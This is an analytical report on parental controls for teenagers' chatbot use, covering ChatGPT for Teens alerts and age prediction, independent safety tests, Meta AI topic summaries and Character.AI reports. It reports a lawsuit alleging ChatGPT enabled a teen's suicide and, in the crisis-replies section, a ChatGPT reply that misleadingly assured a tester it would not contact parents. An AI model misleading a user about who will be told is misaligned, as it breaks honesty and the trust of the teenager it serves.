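In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT acted as an enabler, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that Raine had discussed suicide with the chatbot for months, and that OpenAI blamed his death on his "misuse" of it.

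OpenAI also promised better safeguards, and it released parental controls on 29 September 2025. The first alerts concerned suicide and self-harm. The company has since added several more:

- In July 2026 it began to tell parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. According to a note in OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch announcement, these alerts are not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.
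- On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens and announced alerts about eating disorders. Those alerts went live on 10 September.
- By late November 2026 it was gradually introducing notices for parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends a teenager's account, over a serious concern about violence.

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for users it knows or suspects to be 13 to 17. It is not a separate app. Unlike the alerts, these safeguards don't need a linked parent.

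### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company places users in the teen version, which has the safeguards, if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The software, which OpenAI calls age prediction, uses the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and their stated age. Adults it misclassifies as teenagers can leave the teen version by proving their age.

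The Institute tested age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Its testers wrote as young adolescents would, about middle school homework, puberty and needing their parents to drive them places. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, and some gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

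The result is worrying but doesn't show that age prediction never works. If the Institute used five accounts, a system that moves 40% of such accounts within a week would miss all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The software may also need more than a week, because account age is one of its signals. But a 13-year-old could have many conversations in that time. The Institute adds that a parent who reads a reply suited to a 13-year-old may wrongly conclude that the safeguards are on.

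Parents who link accounts can avoid part of this problem. When OpenAI introduced the controls, before it had age prediction, it called linking the most effective way for parents to get their teenager the age-appropriate version. But OpenAI removes the controls and stops the alerts if it decides that a linked teenager has turned 18, so a mistake about the teenager's age could still end the parent's oversight. OpenAI notifies both the parent and the teenager when this happens.

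### Linking, settings and defaults

A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If the parents live apart, only one of them will receive alerts.

The table shows the main settings described on OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as of late November 2026. ChatGPT Work is a part of the product that can run code and visit websites.

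| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Limits graphic content, viral challenges, sexual and violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Safety notifications | Sends alerts to the parent | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's chats to improve its models | On |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT personalise replies with what it has stored about the teenager | On in most places |
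| Health | Lets the teenager connect health data | On where available |
| Voice mode and image generation | Makes these features available | On |
| Network access and cloud browser | Let ChatGPT Work use online services and websites | On |
| Study mode and study hours | Start new chats in a tutoring mode, always or at set times | Off |
| Quiet hours | Block ChatGPT at set times | Off |

A parent who links accounts and changes no settings gets alerts and a content filter, but no limits on time or features. ChatGPT for Teens already turns on the filter for teenagers without a linked parent, so linking now adds little by default except the alerts. Parents have to set quiet hours themselves, and most parents don't use optional tools.

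The default for model training seems to have changed in 2026. A summer version of OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists it as off, while the autumn versions list it as on.

A teenager cannot change the settings that a parent manages, but the Institute's testers found ways around both quiet hours and study hours. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so turning off a feature during a worrying chat may not affect that chat.

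Linking accounts doesn't let parents read conversations, see the chat history or watch activity as it happens. OpenAI's support staff won't give them a transcript after an alert either.

If a teenager unlinks the accounts, the parent loses control of the settings and stops receiving alerts. OpenAI then notifies the parent. This notice may be useful, because unlinking can be a sign that the teenager is in distress. But the teenager may equally have wanted to get rid of quiet hours, and the parent has to work out the reason.

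A stricter link would have costs too. Teenagers who could never leave might refuse the invitation, or open a second account that nobody supervises.

### How an alert reaches a parent

Software flags prompts that suggest serious self-harm or, since September 2026, disordered eating. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material and decide whether it is serious enough to tell the parent. If it is, OpenAI notifies the parent by email, text message or push notification, whichever the parent has chosen.

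The alert briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, gives sources of help, but it leaves out what the teenager wrote. Of the two alerts that the Institute published, one says only that a recent prompt may relate to suicide or self-harm, and the other only that the child discussed behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating. Neither gives the time of the conversation, so a parent cannot tell whether it took place ten minutes ago or the previous evening.

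By contrast, OpenAI's own action against the account or conversation triggers alerts about violence, and the review process may differ. The company also notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before OpenAI notifies parents, which it aims to do within an hour of the prompt. Josh Golin, who directs the child advocacy group Fairplay, found it hard to believe that the company had hired enough people to review each chat thoroughly.

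A rough calculation suggests that the number of reviewers is not the main obstacle. In one school year, Gaggle's staff reviewed 8.7 million items from about 6 million pupils, or roughly 1.5 per pupil. If a million teenagers have linked ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI's software flags their messages at the same rate, reviewers would have about 4,000 items to read each day. At two minutes each, that would take about 130 hours, or 17 eight-hour shifts. Long chatbot conversations may take longer to judge than a school email, but OpenAI could afford even four times the work.

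Having the right person available at three in the morning is probably harder. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, pointed out that teenagers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore talk about distress in different ways. Torney also questioned whether the software flags the right conversations, since reviewers do not see the ones it misses and cannot correct those mistakes.

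### The case for eating-disorder alerts

Parents have a clearer role in treating eating disorders than in addressing most of the other dangers on OpenAI's list. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents to help restore the child's weight. Fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever receiving treatment specifically for it, so many families could learn of the problem earlier.

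Fitzsimmons-Craft also cited a 2023 meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. When a condition is this common, a smaller share of alerts are false alarms. The invented school detector that was right in only 8% of its flags would be right in 96% if 22% of pupils had the condition. However, a positive screen is not a diagnosis, and OpenAI presumably doesn't want to alert the parents of one in five teenagers, so it has to decide which cases are serious. When Engadget asked for examples, the company said only that signs of possible "serious self-harm" could trigger an alert.

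The treatment also depends on a therapist who coaches the parents, and an alert doesn't come with one. Fitzsimmons-Craft accepts that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. The alerts could still do more good than harm if they lead families to professional help, but nobody has yet measured how often that happens.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute's test

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published the most detailed test of the alerts on 7 October 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The assessment discloses that the Institute is funded by philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates. It doesn't name these companies, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI or its competitors are among them. The Institute states that it has complete editorial independence.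 OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say in the conclusions.

Common Sense Media also has a working relationship with OpenAI. It advised the company on the original parental controls, and Torney called them a good starting point in OpenAI's announcement. A conflict of interest could therefore bias the Institute in either direction.

In the first part of the test, the Institute created more than a dozen new free accounts with teenagers' ages and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers then played one of four fictional teenagers: one who was suicidal, one harming herself, one restricting her food and one purging. Each account had a single conversation, lasting from under five minutes to an hour. In every conversation, the teenager made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges and revealed more as it went on. None of the accounts produced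 an alert.

The second part came from the Institute's broader test of how ChatGPT responds to mental health problems. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The parent's account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it.

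After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another 13-year-old's account, and 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. This account also produced two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on its topic. OpenAI didn't repeat either alert, although the testers kept raising both subjects.

Common Sense Media found longer delays in an earlier test, in November 2025. Alerts arrived between 24 hours and more than 48 hours after explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, and sometimes didn't arrive at all.

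| Accounts | When | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's accounts | November 2025 | Some, but not in every case | 24 to more than 48 hours |
| One long-running account | July to August 2026 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| One long-running account | August to September 2026 | 2 | Under an hour |
| More than a dozen new accounts | August to September 2026 | 0 | |

OpenAI may well have become faster, but two alerts on one account are weak evidence of a general improvement. The Family Online Safety Institute also tested the controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the institute found weaknesses in age checks, delays before settings took effect, risky content and purchases within chats.

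### OpenAI's reply

When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. It then added this requirement to its help page. The Institute checked its records, found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's explanations of the wait don't quite match. Its help page says alerts may take up to a few hours to start after linking. But Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a company representative's explanation that the delay occurs during linking, while OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. If so, the new accounts should have been ready, because the testers had finished linking them before starting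 the test.

The identity checks are sensible, and a three-hour delay would hardly matter to a family that linked accounts months ago. If the delay explains the missing alerts, the first part of the test reveals little about such families. The delay would matter more to a parent who links accounts because the child already seems to be in trouble. Until OpenAI changed the page, that parent had no way of knowing that the alerts were not yet working.

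OpenAI also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. This is a fair point about eating-disorder alerts, which did not exist until 10 September. But OpenAI had offered alerts about suicide or self-harm since September 2025, so the objection doesn't explain a three-day delay in one of those.

### How much the missing alerts prove

The long-running accounts produced 4 alerts from 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, or about 0.5%, but this rate is not the detector's sensitivity.

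One reason is that a parent needs to know that a teenager is in danger, and one timely alert is enough for that. If the teenager writes 50 alarming messages in an evening, 50 alerts would be a nuisance. Sensitivity measured by account would be 100%, because both long-running accounts produced alerts. That figure is no more reliable than the 0.5%, because there were only two accounts and one of the parents would have waited hours or days for an alert.

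The other is that the psychiatrists judged whether ChatGPT's reply should have included a crisis resource, which is a lower bar than telling a parent. Many of their prompts concerned conditions such as depression, psychosis or drug use, and OpenAI doesn't promise alerts about these unless there is also a sign of self-harm, disordered eating or violence.

The new accounts provide better evidence, because each represents one teenager in explicit danger. If the system catches a share *s* of such conversations, the chance that it misses all of *n* conversations is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest sensitivity that is still reasonably compatible with no alerts:

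*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The answer depends on how many accounts could have produced an alert. Half of the fictional teenagers had eating disorders, and any conversations they had before 10 September could not have triggered an alert. If OpenAI is right about the wait, accounts linked for under three hours could not have triggered one either. The table uses 13 accounts, the smallest number above a dozen, and two invented lower numbers.

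| Accounts that could have produced an alert | Highest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 3 | 63% |

If all the accounts were eligible, the alerts miss most first conversations of this kind. In the earlier example of the chain, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 20% would reduce the number of teenagers helped from 28 to 7 out of 1,000. But if only three accounts were eligible, the system might catch more than half. The Institute could narrow this range by publishing how long each account had been linked and when each conversation took place. These figures also treat the accounts as independent tests, although several used the same fictional teenager.

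### Does an account's history matter?

In the Institute's two-part test, only the long-running accounts produced alerts. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would not trigger an alert the first time they mentioned suicide.

This is a reasonable guess, but the accounts differed in other ways. The long-running accounts were paid rather than free, their parents had been linked for longer, and their testers had sent many more prompts. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the new accounts as tests, since few real teenagers open an account, link it to a parent and describe a crisis within minutes.

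Chance could also account for the difference. Assume an account's history doesn't matter and about one crisis-level prompt in 200 produces an alert, as on the long-running accounts. If 13 new accounts each sent 20 such prompts, they would produce 1.3 alerts in total on average, and none about 27% of the time. This model is crude, the number of prompts is invented, and an alert system that worked this way would be poor. Still, the lack of alerts on new accounts is not good evidence that history matters.

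The dates raise a further doubt. The Institute writes that the accounts behind the post-launch alerts had been in use for weeks, but it dates the first of these alerts to 28 August, three days after post-launch testing began. That account could have had weeks of sensitive conversations by then only if testers had used it before the launch.

A better test would vary only the accounts' history. Testers could link 40 accounts for a week, use half of them for homework and half for sensitive subjects, and then run the same crisis conversation on all of them. If only the accounts with a sensitive history produced alerts, the Institute would be right, and OpenAI would have a serious fault to fix.

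The Institute also didn't measure false alarms. All its new accounts belonged to fictional teenagers in danger, so a company could have passed the test by sending an alert about every conversation. To find out whether parents can trust an alert, testers would also need accounts for safe teenagers who write about dark subjects, such as a pupil writing an essay on suicide in *Hamlet*. OpenAI has written that it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. These tests produced so few alerts that OpenAI seems to be doing the opposite in practice, unless its detector is missing cases.

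Even so, the Institute's practical complaint is hard to dismiss. A tester could discuss suicide explicitly for an hour without a parent hearing about it, which most parents would not expect. The Institute found that AI mental health apps designed for teenagers responded to similar disclosures by calling a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. OpenAI may need a higher threshold because it serves far more people, most of whom are not seeking mental health care, but that doesn't explain why it should miss disclosures this explicit.

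In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Torney says that parents who believe the announcement will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. But OpenAI warns on its help page that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Parents who have read only the announcement may watch their child less closely, and unreliable alerts could then leave them knowing less than before.

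### What ChatGPT tells a teenager in crisis

When no alert arrives, the chatbot's reply may be the only thing that prompts the teenager to get help. The Institute gave ChatGPT the same 201 crisis-level prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens:

| The reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
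| Referred to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline or any medical resource | 77% | 74% |

The first row is the most encouraging for parents. They learn much of what they know from their children, and a reply can persuade a teenager to talk to an adult even if no parent's account is linked. The teenager can also choose which adult to talk to, which matters if a parent is the cause of the distress. But teenagers can easily ignore the suggestion, and the Institute didn't measure whether they follow it.

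For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, which is a loss for those who won't talk to anyone they know. Urgent language, such as advice to call emergency services immediately, also became less common. The new teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The Institute tested only from the San Francisco area and didn't check how closely its scorers agreed.

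ChatGPT also sent people to crisis resources when they didn't need them. The experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder warranted crisis resources, but 27 of the replies included them. This result covers the chatbot's replies, not its alerts, but it is the assessment's closest measure of false alarms. Teenagers who repeatedly see crisis resources they don't need may stop noticing them.

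In one misleading reply, ChatGPT assured the tester that it would not contact the parents, although the account was linked to a parent who had alerts turned on. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a teenager would probably take it to mean that their parents would not be told. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT because of this assurance, and whose mother then receives an alert, has good reason to feel deceived and to tell both ChatGPT and her less in future. OpenAI could prevent this by having ChatGPT explain when a parent may hear from the company. Some teenagers would then hold back, but those who still confided in it would know that their parents might be alerted.

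### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI now publishes tests of how its models respond to teenagers on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, but no comparable figures exist for the alerts. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists several basic unknowns, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one when it should. In April 2026, OpenAI reported "good engagement from families", according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union online safety programme.

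OpenAI also has not disclosed how many conversations its software flags, what share of them reviewers dismiss before an alert goes out, how many reviewers it employs or how long they spend on each case. It hasn't published error rates for age prediction either. Engadget asked OpenAI how it handles dangerous conversations about eating disorders on accounts without a linked parent, and the company did not say whether it takes any action.

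There may be good reasons to keep the exact triggers private. Describing them precisely would help teenagers avoid them, and might lead some who need help to ask for it in words that don't trigger an alert. But publishing aggregate figures, such as the number of linked accounts or the median delay, wouldn't show anyone how to avoid the detector.

The largest gap in public knowledge is what happens after a parent receives an alert. OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment and help them contact someone they trust, a professional or a helpline. Nobody outside the company knows how many parents follow this advice, or whether the teenager is better off a month later. Golin argued that OpenAI should have tested such features on a smaller group first, to see whether they both flag the right conversations and improve teenagers' lives.

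OpenAI could still do this with the notices about ended conversations and suspended accounts, which it is already introducing gradually. If it chose at random which linked families get them first, then asked parents and teenagers in families with and without the notices how they were doing, it could measure whether the notices help. It would have to keep sending self-harm alerts to everyone, since withholding those for an experiment would be hard to justify.

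## Topic summaries for parents from Meta AI and Character.AI

Meta and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, have both offered parents routine reports on their teenagers' chatbot use that leave out the messages. ChatGPT's parental controls can send alerts, but in a week without any, parents aren't told whether their teenager has been asking about algebra or loneliness.

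### What Meta shows parents

In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised that parents would be able to see which topics their teenagers discussed with the company's AI characters and its assistant, Meta AI, and to block the characters. But in January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version, so the topic summaries cover only the assistant.

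Meta released the summaries in April 2026 in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil, for parents who already supervised a teenager on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. The summaries did not cover the separate Meta AI app until October, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*. For almost six months, a teenager could keep a subject out of the summaries by using that app instead.

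Meta sorts teenagers' questions into 16 broad topics, from Academics to Vehicles, and shows parents a list of up to ten of them. The list covers only the last seven days, so a parent who checks it once every four weeks misses three quarters of the days. If a question falls into any one category within a topic, Meta displays the topic with all its possible categories, so a parent may see "mental health" when the teenager asked about a sprained ankle.

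Parents will see the general topic of a question even when Meta AI refuses to answer it. Meta wants the assistant to direct teenagers to help instead of discussing suicide, eating disorders or sex with them. But the software cannot categorise messages that are very short or lack context. Meta gives the example of a greeting, though a message that says only "I can't do this any more" might also not be categorised.

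Meta also gives parents eleven conversation starters, developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center. In one, the parent asks whether the teenager has heard of anyone getting into an interesting situation because of AI, since friends are an easier subject than the teenager's own behaviour. In another, the parent asks whether AI has ever felt easier to ask than a real person. The accompanying tip is to promise not to judge, and to accept that teenagers will work some things out alone or with friends. In the last, the parent invites the teenager to show them how they use AI, which is the closest Meta comes to encouraging co-use. The guidance is that parents should ideally look at the topics with their teenager and avoid reacting with alarm.

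Meta handles emergencies separately from the topic list. In July 2026 it launched the self-harm alerts it had promised, for parents using Instagram supervision in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta promises them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year. An AI system looks for signs that a teenager may be at risk, including subtle references to self-harm, and a person reviews each flagged chat before the alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, so some alerts will be false alarms. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user seems to be at imminent risk of suicide, which could help teenagers whose parents never signed up for supervision.

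### What a topic leaves out

Suppose three teenagers write to Meta AI. One is writing a biology essay on the causes of depression, another wants to help a friend who keeps crying at school, and the third feels hopeless and can't sleep. If the software files all three messages under Health and Well-being, their parents see identical entries, each with "mental health" among the categories.

The software may not sort the questions that way. Meta gives the example of a teenager who wants to cheer up a friend whose siblings ignore him, and puts it under Relationships. The essay could end up under Academics. The parents don't know how the software sorted the questions, so they can't infer from the topic what their child wrote.

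Suppose that 1,000 supervised teenagers use Meta AI in a given week, that 10 of them write about a personal crisis, and that the software files all of these messages under Health and Well-being. The table uses these invented numbers to compare what parents could conclude from reports with different amounts of detail.

| What the parent sees | Teenagers in crisis | Other teenagers with the same entry | Chance that the teenager is in crisis |
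|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| "Health and Well-being", with all its categories | 10 | 396 | 2.5% |
| Only the category the teenager asked about, "mental health" | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| The category, and that the question was about the teenager's own life | 10 | 15 | 40% |

Meta's version of the entry should hardly change what a parent believes. A more detailed entry would be far more informative, but it would give teenagers less privacy. In the last row, the parents of 15 teenagers who are not in crisis learn that their child has told a chatbot about private feelings.

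A topic that appears every week is even less informative. If a teenager often asks about workouts, Health and Well-being will be on the list whether or not something is wrong that week. The parent should get an alert if the teenager mentions self-harm, but may not get one if the teenager is being bullied or has started drinking, which a parent could also help with.

### Character.AI's reports

Parental Insights, which Character.AI launched in March 2025, reported how much teenagers used the app but not what topics they discussed. According to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025), parents received a weekly email with their teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters the teenager talked to most and the time spent with each one. Parents had already sued the company at least twice over children's self-harm and suicide. Users under 18 could have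 the report sent to a parent's email address (Waters, 2025, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*), so teenagers who didn't want a parent to know about the app could choose not to send it.

Character.AI's list of characters was potentially more useful than a list of topics. Two hours a day with a character that plays a boyfriend or a therapist is different from two hours with a wizard, and a parent can see the difference without reading any messages. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the site's characters. Parental Insights did not exist then, so nobody can know whether a weekly report would have led his family to step in.

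In October 2025 Character.AI went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit until the cut-off. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, and that parents can still get reports.

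Character.AI's reports to parents seem to have become less detailed. ConductAtlas, a website that keeps copies of companies' policies, has a version of Character.AI's safety page in which the reports still include the top characters. But k-ID, the company that answers questions about the feature, has a help text copied from Character.AI that mentions only how long the teenager spent in the app and when. Parents cannot use the link to set a time limit. The two texts also differ on whether a teenager needs a parent's approval to stop sharing.

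Banning the chats probably protected more teenagers than the reports did, because parents didn't have to do anything. The ban also left little to report. Teenagers who pass as adults can still talk to the characters, but they are unlikely to have invited a parent to supervise an adult account.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app, which is to keep operating. The sale still faces a court hearing in December and resistance from state regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

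The regulators' main concern is the users' data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale. The attorneys general say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Parental Insights did not show parents the messages, but Character.AI stored them, so leaving them out of the reports gives teenagers some privacy from their families but none from the company.

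### What parents notice from outside a conversation

A summary is most useful if it covers things that parents would not otherwise notice. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) looked for such things by comparing what teenagers and parents write about AI companions on Reddit. The term "companions" here covers apps such as Character.AI, as well as general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them for company, emotional support or roleplay.

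The researchers started with 3.2 million posts from January 2023 to July 2026, in six forums for parents and two for teenagers. They used keywords and an AI model to narrow these to 1,628 relevant posts, 1,489 from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parents'. A second model, GPT-5.4, labelled the uses, risks and benefits that each post mentioned. Two people independently coded 100 of the posts to check the labels.

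| What the post mentions | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment and dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Benefit: emotional support | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what a parent can see from outside the conversation. Dependence can show outside the chat, such as when a light is on under the bedroom door at two in the morning, so parents write about it almost as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages leave no such trace, but they stand out when a parent scrolls through the chat. Venting about a fight with a friend is hard to notice even there, because it looks like any other conversation.

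The apps that each group mentioned fit this explanation. Parents mentioned general assistants about as often as teenagers did, but companion apps only half as often (24% of posts versus 49%). The exception was PolyBuzz, a companion app that parents mentioned more often than teenagers did, typically because they had just found it on a child's phone.

Parents' responses to AI also depended on what they could see. Of their posts, 39% described restricting use, 37% described supervision, usually by reading chat logs, and 32% described talking to the child about rules or risks, often after finding sexual content. Only four posts (3%) described using the AI together, all with young children. Berkane and colleagues doubt that using it together would reveal much about teenagers' use of chatbots for emotional support, since few would confide in a chatbot with a parent watching.

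Another plausible explanation for the figures is that parents' forums attract people with a problem. A father who discovers that his daughter asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend may think it harmless and never post about it, but if he found sexual messages, he might ask for advice on Reddit. The study also compares unrelated families, so it can't show what any parent failed to notice about their own child.

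The sample is also weak because Reddit users are not typical of parents or teenagers, nobody verified the teenagers' ages, and many of the parents' posts concern much younger children. If the 139 parents' posts were a random sample, the margin of error on the 19% would be about seven percentage points. The gap between 19% and 31% is too large for chance alone to explain, but differences in who posts could easily produce it. The percentages are shares of posts rather than people, and a teenager's complaint that Character.AI was down could count as a relevant post.

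The explanation is still useful for judging the reports. Screen time mostly measures something parents can already notice, though a dashboard will be more accurate than their impressions and will show use while they are asleep. A conversation about a fight with a friend would otherwise leave no trace, but Meta's summary can include it, probably under Relationships. The entry won't stand out, though, because many harmless questions produce the same one. The study cannot show whether parents notice more with such a summary, since most of its posts predate Meta's launch and only two name Meta AI.

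### Should parents see more?

Vague topics protect teenagers who want to keep something from their parents. Meta's Relationships topic covers friendships, couples and self-identity, and parents see all three listed whichever one the teenager asked about. A boy who asks whether he might be gay therefore produces the same entry as a boy who asks about a quarrel with his best friend. Meta's list is much less likely to out him than school monitoring software, which shows staff what pupils have written.

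A teenager who trusts that their parents will see only general topics also has less reason to switch to a chatbot their parents don't supervise. When a parent asks about a topic, the teenager can decide how much to say. This matters because parents learn most of what they know about their children from what the children choose to tell them.

The list may also start conversations that parents and teenagers would not otherwise have. Berkane and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. They recommend such conversations over closer monitoring, partly because a parent needs to know what a teenager gets from a chatbot before deciding to take it away. One teenager in their study wrote that they no longer told their parents or friends anything, only ChatGPT, so removing the app might leave that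 teenager with nobody to talk to.

The opposing argument is that many parents will misread the list. Health and Well-being also covers "substance use and recovery", so a mother who overlooks Meta's explanatory note could accuse her son of taking drugs when he had asked about acne, which could make him more secretive. Another parent may see School, Entertainment and Travel for a month, conclude that all is well and become less watchful, even though the teenager has been confiding in a different chatbot.

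Software can also put a conversation under the wrong topic. The Reddit study gives a rough idea of how hard the sorting is. GPT-5.4's labels for romantic or sexual use matched the human labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, about the same as the agreement between the two human labelers. For emotional support as a benefit, its kappa was only 0.57, compared with 0.78 between the humans. Meta uses different software on a different kind of text, and each of these scores is based on a few dozen posts or fewer. But if Meta's software has the same weakness, it will make more mistakes with conversations about emotional support, which parents are already most likely to miss.

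Meta's evidence that its tools help is weak. In its April announcement, Meta says it is encouraged that the supervision tools are "proving helpful to families" and points to the growing number of supervised teenagers. Enrolment shows that parents want the tools, but not that they or their children talk more as a result. Meta could test this without a large study. If 20% of parents would talk to their child about AI without the summary, comparing about 300 randomly chosen families who have it with 300 who don't would probably be enough to detect a rise to 30%.

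I think Meta is right to keep the topics vague, provided that its alerts work. The list is a poor way to detect a crisis, and making it detailed enough to do so would expose many teenagers who are not in one. Meta could reduce misunderstandings by putting its warning about the categories next to the list. It could not safely name only the harmless categories, such as fitness, because parents would soon work out that an unnamed entry meant something sensitive. Parents can get better detail from the teenager, who can see the same list and explain what the questions were about.

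## Parents and specialists judging the same chatbot conversations

A parent who finds a list of topics too vague might want to read the conversation itself. ChatGPT and Meta AI don't let parents do this, but researchers have shown parents conversations between young people and chatbots and asked what they would do about them.

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave the same conversations to parents and to people with a background in developmental psychology. The researchers picked eight excerpts from 253 chat logs donated by 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts read up to four excerpts each, saying aloud what they found good or worrying.

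### Single events and patterns

The parents tended to judge by single events, often rating a conversation as high risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange. The experts paid more attention to patterns, such as whether a subject kept coming back, how much time the teenager spent on it and whether things were getting worse.

Parents and experts also disagreed about when parents should be alerted. One mother said that if her child wrote a suicidal message, "I want a text right now so I can help my child". Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters too. The experts generally wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, and otherwise preferred the chatbot to suggest a helpline or a professional. After a passing mention of self-harm or suicide, one expert would start with a hotline and tell the parents only "if it starts becoming a pattern".

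The groups overlapped, though. Another expert would report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Five parents and seven experts thought romantic roleplay could be acceptable, depending on things like the teenager's maturity and the character's age, while four parents and two experts opposed it for anyone under 18. (That makes nine parents, one more than took part, so the paper seems to count someone twice.)

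Some of the parents' objections concerned values rather than danger. One parent disliked a storyline that resembled cheating because she had taught her children to value commitment. Training in psychology doesn't make someone a better judge of such values. But Yu and colleagues point out that experts may welcome a reply that affirms a teenager's same-sex attraction, while a conservative parent may consider it harmful. Alerting parents to every "sensitive" subject could therefore out a teenager who is in no danger.

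### One breakup judged in two ways

In one excerpt, a character based on the video game hero Alan Wake comforts a teenager who is heartbroken after a toxic relationship. Suppose two teenagers, Ruth and Tom, confide in this character after similar breakups.

On the first night, Ruth writes that she doesn't want to be alive any more. She never brings this up again, and the next day she chats about a school play. Tom writes nothing alarming. He talks to the character for 20 minutes a night in the first week and three hours a night by the sixth. He keeps asking whether to go back to his ex, and the character keeps telling him to follow his heart. He gradually stops mentioning his friends.

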